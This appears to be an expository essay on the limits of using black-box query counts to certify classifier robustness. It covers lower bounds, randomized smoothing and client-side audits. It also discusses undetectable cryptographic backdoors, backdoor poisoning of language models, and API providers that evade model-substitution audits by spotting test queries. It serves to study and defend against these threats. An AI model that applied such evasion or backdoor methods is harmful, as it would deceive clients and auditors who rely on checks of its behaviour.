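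Limiting the number of changed words in a text doesn't preserve the true class as reliably as limiting changes to pixel brightness in an image. Replacing "good" with "awful" changes one word and turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one, so the classifier should change its answer. Testers can also limit how far the meaning may shift, but then they need another program to measure meaning, and its mistakes affect the score.

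With tabular data, even the range used to draw random starting points can determine the query count. Suppose a bank's classifier approves any applicant with an income above 80,000. If the tester draws incomes uniformly between 0 and 100,000, 20% of the draws qualify and random sampling takes 5 queries on average. If the range extends to a million, 92% qualify and the average falls to 1.09, although the classifier is the same and neither range is obviously correct.

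The columns don't share a unit either, so a year of age can't be compared directly with a euro of income. Occupations such as "nurse" and "electrician" have no halfway point. The tester can assign a weight to each change, as Lowd and Meek did for their spammer, and forbid changes that an applicant couldn't make, such as becoming ten years younger. Random rows will also include impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. If the service rejects such rows without classifying them, the rules must specify whether those queries count.

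DNA is closer to the image case, because a sequence of fixed length has an obvious uniform distribution over its four letters. A sequence of 100 letters has only 300 neighbours that differ by one letter. A uniformly random graph, by contrast, contains about half of all possible links. For 50 records, that is about 612 of 1,225, probably far more than in any real set of identity records.

Using the same search program everywhere wouldn't make the counts comparable. *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (2017) proposes Bayesian optimisation as a general strategy for attacking any classifier. The method fits a statistical estimate to the classifier's replies so far and uses it to choose the next query, but the paper notes that such methods typically perform worse on inputs with more dimensions, such as images. The program could therefore need more queries for a photograph with 150,528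 values than for a ten-column table because it works better on small problems.

The possible range of counts also differs between kinds of input. A table with ten yes-or-no columns has only 1,024 possible rows, so an attack that never repeats a query needs at most 1,024 queries. A count of 1,000 would be close to the maximum for that table, but SimBA averaged more than 1,000 queries in successful runs against an undefended ImageNet network.

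## Whether a query count can back a guarantee

Apart from sampling error, a measured query count is an upper bound on the number of queries the best possible search program needs. A client who wants to rely on the classifier needs a lower bound, a number of queries below which every program almost always fails.

### From one adversary to all of them

Cryptographers state security as a lower bound. Their guarantees have the form

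$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}_q} \Pr[A \text{ succeeds}] \le \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{A}_q$ is the set of all adversaries that make at most $q$ queries, usually with a limit on computing time too, and $\delta$ is a tiny probability. Take a cipher with a 128-bit key for which the best attack is to try keys one at a time. An adversary who tries a trillion keys, about $2^{40}$, finds the right one with probability $2^{-88}$. Nobody has proved that practical ciphers have no faster attack, so these guarantees rest on assumptions, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to refute the main ones.

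This form doesn't carry over directly to a single, fixed classifier. If a winning picture exists, some program sends it straight away, and a statement about all programs has to cover that program even if nobody knows which one it is. A cipher avoids this problem because its user draws the key at random, and a program with one key built in is right for only a tiny share of keys. A lower bound for classifiers also needs something random that the adversary doesn't know.

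### Training data as the secret

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke treat the training data as the secret. Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the learning algorithm and the true class of every input, but not which examples the supplier drew for training. It may send the classifier at most $q$ queries and sees only the labels returned. It must then write down a rule for altering every input by at most $\epsilon$, with no further access to the classifier.

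The adversarial risk is the share of natural inputs that have an error within $\epsilon$. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries $q$ at which some adversary achieves at least half of that risk, for at least 99% of training sets. It therefore describes a learning algorithm, whereas the 2019 score describes one trained classifier. It also covers an attack on all inputs at once. With a query complexity of 1,000, the adversary could make 1,000 queries in total and then fool the classifier on at least half of the vulnerable inputs without further queries.

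The main lower bound comes from a counting argument. With two possible labels, $q$ replies can form at most $2^q$ different sequences, so the adversary can end up with at most $2^q$ different rules. Suppose that no single rule works for more than a share $s$ of training sets. All the rules together then cover at most a share $2^q s$. If the adversary may fail on a share $\kappa$ of training sets, it needs $2^q s \ge 1 - \kappa$, or

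$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}.$$

Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary. When the errors fall in very different places depending on the training set, the entropy is high, $s$ is small, and the adversary needs more queries.

Because of the logarithm, even a very small $s$ guarantees few queries. If the best rule works for one training set in a million and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the bound is 20 queries. A guarantee of 1,000 queries would need an $s$ of about $10^{-301}$. The bound applies to replies that contain only a label. If the service returned a probability rounded to two decimal places, each reply could take 101 values, and the same argument would guarantee only 3 queries instead of 20.

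Głuch and Urbanke apply the idea to two invented tasks. In the first, the inputs are points on two parallel line segments of length $m$, one for each class, and the algorithm is 1-nearest-neighbour, which gives an input the label of the closest of $2m$ training examples. The boundary runs unevenly between the segments, and where examples of one class are sparse, it can cross that class's segment and cause errors. Finding one crossing tells the adversary nothing about crossings far away, so it has to search the whole length. They prove that the number of queries the adversary needs grows at least in proportion to $m$.

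Other algorithms give very different results on the same task. If the algorithm fits a straight line, the adversary can locate it with two binary searches, however many training examples there were. A support vector machine puts the line as far as possible from both classes, so no perturbation within the limit of a tenth of the gap causes an error. Its adversarial risk is therefore 0, and so is its query complexity, because the adversary needs no queries to achieve half of that risk. The safest of the three classifiers has the lowest query complexity, so the figure means little without the adversarial risk.

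The second task is to tell apart two concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network used for this squares its internal values, so its boundary is always an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke cite an earlier experiment with $d = 500$ and a million training points, in which such a network had an estimated error rate of $10^{-20}$, yet half of the inputs were within about 0.18 of an error. They argue that an attack needs a number of queries at least proportional to $d$. They proved this for a simpler case, in which the errors form a single cap on one of the spheres, facing in a random direction. Extending the proof to the trained network depends on a conjecture that its errors are at least as hard to locate. An ellipsoid takes about $d^2$ numbers to describe, so they expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough for an attack.

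A further theorem links the bound to accuracy. If the error rate is at most $\delta$ and the adversarial risk at least $\eta$, then

$$\mathrm{QC} \ge \log_2 \frac{\eta}{3C\delta},$$

where $C$ is larger when different training sets lead to errors in the same places. With $C = 1$, about the best possible value, the sphere network's error rate of $10^{-20}$ guarantees 64 queries. A classifier that gets 5% of inputs wrong on a two-class task is guaranteed 3 at most.

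None of this gives a useful number for a network like ResNet-50. Calculating $s$ requires knowing where the errors fall for every training set the supplier might have drawn, and finding them for each set takes a full training run. Many suppliers also train on public collections such as ImageNet. The adversary then knows the training set, and only the randomness of the training process remains secret.

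A supplier could deliberately add secret randomness. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that works on any classifier and at most doubles its error rate. The number of queries it guarantees is proportional to the distance between the classes divided by $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change to the input. For a CIFAR-10 picture $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so, ignoring constants, a guarantee of 100 queries covers only changes smaller than 1/5,500 of the distance between the classes.

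### Equal statistics, unequal query counts

A supplier who cannot establish a lower bound cannot always make up for it by publishing other statistics. Hwang and Seok (2026) constructed a counterexample using backdoors in *What Response Marginals Miss*. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that makes a classifier return a label the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. In their setting, the searcher is a defender who has a list of $H$ possible classifiers, knows how each would respond to every query, and must find a trigger that works on the one actually running.

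They built two families of classifiers, called FAST and SLOW. Every trigger has the same success rate on a FAST classifier as on its SLOW counterpart. If someone picks a classifier from either family at random, each query also returns each label with the same probability. Yet the number of queries that the best possible search needs in the worst case grows with the logarithm of $H$ for FAST and in proportion to $H$ for SLOW:

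| Possible classifiers ($H$) | FAST | SLOW | Either family, if replies show only whether the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 3,072 | 11 | 1,023 | 3,071 |

With 24 classifiers, the difference comes from 16 of them. In FAST, one query splits these 16 by label into two groups of eight, the next splits each group in half, and four queries single out one classifier. A SLOW query also splits the 16 into two groups of eight. But SLOW contains a set of eight classifiers from which each query can separate at most one, so in the worst case a search has to eliminate them one by one. The difference remains even if the search is allowed a 50% chance of failure. With 3,072 classifiers, SLOW then still requires at least 511 queries.

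Hwang and Seok also trained real ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 to behave like both families for the first three sizes in the table. All 6,048 replies they checked matched the design, so the exact minimums apply to those networks too.

These minimums hold for every possible search program, as a guarantee requires. Hwang and Seok could calculate them because their defender starts with a finite list of classifiers and a complete table of replies. Nobody can write such a list for a commercial service, and an attacker has no complete table of its replies. The result still shows that two services can have identical success rates and reply frequencies while one takes a hundred times as many queries to search as the other.

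### What random trials can rule out

Random sampling gives a real guarantee, though about something else. Suppose a tester draws $n$ independent inputs and none of them reaches the threshold. If a share $p$ of all inputs would have reached it, the chance of this result was $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

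After 1,000 unsuccessful trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of inputs reach the threshold, which can still be many inputs. The probability that all 1,000 trials miss a region covering 0.1% of the input space is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. The tester needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of hitting it.

The limit on $p$ also doesn't apply to a cleverer adversary. In the earlier example of a logistic classifier with its threshold 6 standard deviations up, about one random picture in a billion reached the threshold, but a hill climber reached it in about 290 queries. Even a billion random trials could easily all have failed against that classifier.

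A tester can't apply this formula to the queries within a search, because they aren't independent, but can apply it to whole runs if those are independent. If 100 runs from random starting inputs all fail within the budget, the tester can guarantee, at 95% confidence, that this program with this budget succeeds from at most about 3% of starting inputs.

Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, apply random trials to the surroundings of individual pictures. They call a picture robust if the classifier gets fewer than a share $\kappa$ of the slightly altered versions wrong, with $\kappa$ set to 1 in 10,000. For each picture, they keep drawing random alterations until an exact binomial test can decide, at a chosen confidence, whether the share is above or below $\kappa$. They then report a lower limit on the share of pictures that are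 robust in this sense. Some of their results on CIFAR-10, as percentages, are:

| Training | Correct on unaltered pictures | Gradient attack fails | Robust to random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 84.20 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.90 |
| PRL, designed for random alterations | 93.82 | 0.71 | 90.63 |

PRL has the best score in the last column and the worst in the one before it. Nearly all its pictures have an adversarial example nearby, but these examples are so rare that random alterations almost never hit one. The last column is useful to a client worried about camera noise or dust on a lens, but almost useless to one worried about an attacker.

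The test also takes many queries. If no alteration tried on a picture causes an error, it takes about 30,000 queries to reach 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 alterations would. A tester who checks the result repeatedly and stops as soon as it is conclusive will be wrong more often than the stated confidence implies, unless the test allows for the repeated checks. Mu and Lim don't mention such an allowance.

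### Certified radii

A certificate covers every alteration up to a stated size, no matter how the adversary finds it. Randomized smoothing can produce a certificate using only queries, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a well-known version in 2019. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. If the adversary alters the picture by a small amount, the noisy copies of the old and new pictures still overlap heavily, so $p$ can't change much. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the alteration. Even then, after a change of length $r$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, the probability is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the area under the bell curve.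 This stays above one half, so the label can't change, as long as

$$r < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The tester has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the 3/n rule applies again. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, $p$ is at least 0.997 at 95% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the certified radius is about 0.69. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, a change of that size shifts each color value by about 3 on the 255-point scale. Using 100,000 copies would raise the radius only to about 1.0, even if they all got the same label.

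No adversary can change the smoothed label within that radius, even with access to the weights and unlimited queries, apart from a 5% chance that the certificate is wrong because of an unrepresentative sample. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the one underneath, and doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. More noise allows a larger radius but usually lowers accuracy. A certificate around a photograph is also irrelevant to the noise-to-class count, because a search that starts from static doesn't need to go near the photograph.

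The guarantees compare as follows:

| Evidence | What it limits | Adversaries covered |
|---|---|---|
| Average query count | nothing from below | none beyond the program tested |
| No success in $n$ random trials | share of inputs that succeed | random sampling |
| Binomial test around a picture | share of nearby inputs that are errors | random alterations |
| Randomized smoothing | changes of label within $R$ | all, with any number of queries |
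| Query-complexity theorem | success with at most $q$ queries | all that don't know the secret |

A client can do the smoothing itself by sending the noisy copies and taking the majority label. At a tenth of a cent per query, 1,000 copies cost a dollar per photograph. The certificate then holds even if the supplier built the classifier dishonestly, provided that the service always treats the same input the same way, regardless of the client's earlier queries.

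### The client's check

The 2019 proposal promises the client something more modest than a guarantee, which is a way to check the supplier's number. Canim and colleagues don't set out a procedure, but a workable one would have these steps:

1. The supplier publishes the search program with all its settings, the threshold, the temperature, the budget, and the query counts of its individual runs for each class.
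2. The client draws its own random starting inputs and runs the same program against the service.
3. The client takes the logarithm of every count, on both sides, and compares the two averages with a standard test.
4. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, the client asks for an explanation or rejects the claim.

The logarithms keep a few very long runs from dominating the comparison. If the natural logarithms of the counts have a standard deviation of $s$, the number of runs that each side needs to detect an $r$-fold difference is

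$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{(\ln r)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a false alarm in 5% of tests, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose that $s$ is 1.2, so that a run one standard deviation above the middle takes 3.3 times as many queries. Detecting a 1.5-fold difference then takes 138 runs on each side. At 1,000 queries per run, the client sends 138,000 queries, which cost $138 at the same price as before. They take almost eight hours if sent one after another at 0.2 seconds each. Detecting a twofold difference takes about 50 runs on each side, and detecting a 1.2-fold difference takes about 680.

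Those figures are for one class. A client that checks a thousand classes needs 138 million queries and, with a 5% false-alarm rate, should expect about 50 false alarms from an honest supplier. To reduce that number, it would have to demand stronger evidence for each class, which takes more runs. Runs that reach the query budget are a further problem because the logarithms of their true query counts are unknown. If there are many such runs, the client would do better to compare survival curves.

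Replaying a run could take much less work. To address their other problem, a provider who substitutes a cheaper model, Canim and colleagues suggest publishing the seeds that fix a program's random choices, so that two copies of a model should give identical answers. The same idea would work for query counts. If the supplier publishes each run's seed and the service always gives the same reply to the same input, the client can repeat a run and should get exactly the same query count. A few replays could expose a substituted model. However, tiny rounding differences between computers can change which queries a search makes, and a supplier who knows the seeds can predict every query and store the right replies in advance.

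### Passing the check with a weak classifier

A match shows that the results are consistent with the supplier's claim. The claim could still be off by a factor of 1.2, because a test with 138 runs would detect a difference of that size only about a quarter of the time. Even if the claim is exactly right, it applies to only one program.

A supplier can publish an impressive query count without lying by measuring it with a weak attack and naming that attack. For example, it could use Sign-OPT on a network with a defence that Sign-OPT rarely beats. Every client who ran Sign-OPT would then confirm the score.

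The supplier can also train the classifier against the program it publishes, or distort the probabilities to confuse that program in particular. In each case the client's measurement matches the supplier's, because the classifier or the service does produce that result under the published test.

Clients can make it harder for a supplier to tune its classifier to the test by also running a program that the supplier didn't choose. Suppose the published program needs 5,000 queries, but a second program that usually performs about as well on similar networks needs only 200. The client would have good reason to suspect that the supplier had tuned the classifier to the test. Better still, an independent body could pick the programs after the supplier has committed to a fixed version of the model. The supplier can commit by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, although someone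 then has to verify that the service uses those weights.

A dishonest supplier could also detect a test run by its near-duplicate queries, as in stateful detection, and switch to a sturdier model until the run ended. To check for this, the client could save some of the pictures from a run and resend them later, one at a time, from another account and among ordinary requests. A fixed classifier would give the same replies as before. If the replies match for all 50 of 50 resent pictures, the 3/n rule limits the share with altered replies to about 6%. This check works better for runs that start from photographs, because a picture of static looks odd even on its own.

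### Undetectable backdoors

Some weaknesses would escape every test a client could run. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it and keep a secret key that lets them get any answer they want by slightly altering any input. No efficient query-based test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one without the key.

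The theorem covers every training procedure. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse (one-way functions), an assumption that most of modern cryptography also depends on. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the classifiers with and without the backdoor give different answers.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on past applications and find nothing wrong. The company can still sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the bank approves the loan.

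Suppose the honest classifier takes 5,000 queries to fool. The client will also measure about 5,000 on the version with the backdoor, because a noticeably different count would distinguish the two, which no efficient search can do. The company can fool the backdoored version with one query. Both counts are correct for their respective adversaries, but no efficient search would lead the client to the one-query attack.

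Access to the weights doesn't always help either. For two ways of training simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the trainer can hide a backdoor even from an inspector who sees the weights and the training data, again under cryptographic assumptions. The trainer only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that such backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. Even if someone invented a training method that left no adversarial examples, a dishonest supplier could produce a classifier that no efficient test could distinguish from one trained that way, but that had an adversarial example next to every input.

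The theorem doesn't make attacks easier for outsiders, who lack the key and would find the backdoor no more easily than the client. A published count could therefore still fairly describe how many queries they need. The client can also neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Randomized smoothing works on any classifier, including a malicious one, so it blocks every backdoor whose alterations to the input are smaller than the certified radius. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a supplier who knows how much noise the client will add can design the backdoor to use larger alterations.

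*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes a limit on installing such a backdoor when the attacker can influence a model only through the labels of some of its training examples. If ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, training can't install it. In experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both had high success rates with an easily learned secret rule, and both did no better than chance with a rule designed to be unlearnable.

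Kaneko's result helps a supplier who worries that an outsider has tampered with its data. It is little help to a client who distrusts the supplier, because a supplier can choose the weights and random numbers directly. The defender in Kaneko's result also has the model's weights and a set of labelled triggers, and the client of a classification service has neither.

### Which model is answering

A narrower question also affects the client's check: whether a service is running the model it advertises. Canim and colleagues raised this question for classifiers in 2019, and later work has taken it up for language models that customers' programs query through an API. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat it as a statistical test of whether the replies come from the advertised model's distribution.

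Tests based only on the returned text often failed to identify the model. A common way to save money is to store a model's weights with fewer digits, which changes its replies only slightly. Programs trained to distinguish the original models' text from that of these cheaper copies were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When asked what they were, the models could often name their family and developer but gave unreliable answers about their size or precision, and an instruction from the provider could make them claim another identity.

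Cai and colleagues also consider a provider that tries to evade detection. It can send only some requests to the cheaper model, which dilutes the evidence, or recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises the same concern about any audit that depends on specially constructed queries, of which a query-count test is an extreme case.

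Newer methods use ordinary requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for customers who have their own copy of the advertised model. The customer sends 200 everyday prompts and uses the copy to score how surprising each reply is, in standard deviations from what is typical for the model. The test then adjusts the copy's temperature until the scores centre on zero, since an honest provider may use a different temperature. If too many replies still score above 3, this suggests that another model wrote some of the text.

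On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a different model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. But it failed to detect one substitute, the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. Even with 400 requests, the test didn't detect a 10% share of replies from that version, and with 200 requests it detected a 25% share only 7% of the time.

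Where a test like this works, an independent laboratory could measure the query count on its own copy of a public model, using many search programs as well as white-box attacks. The client would then only have to confirm that the service runs that model, which would take a few hundred ordinary requests instead of 138,000 suspicious ones. The client would still have to find out whether the service rounds its replies, adds noise or blocks repeated queries, because each of these changes the count. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the client has no copy to compare it with, and the published score is again the only reference.
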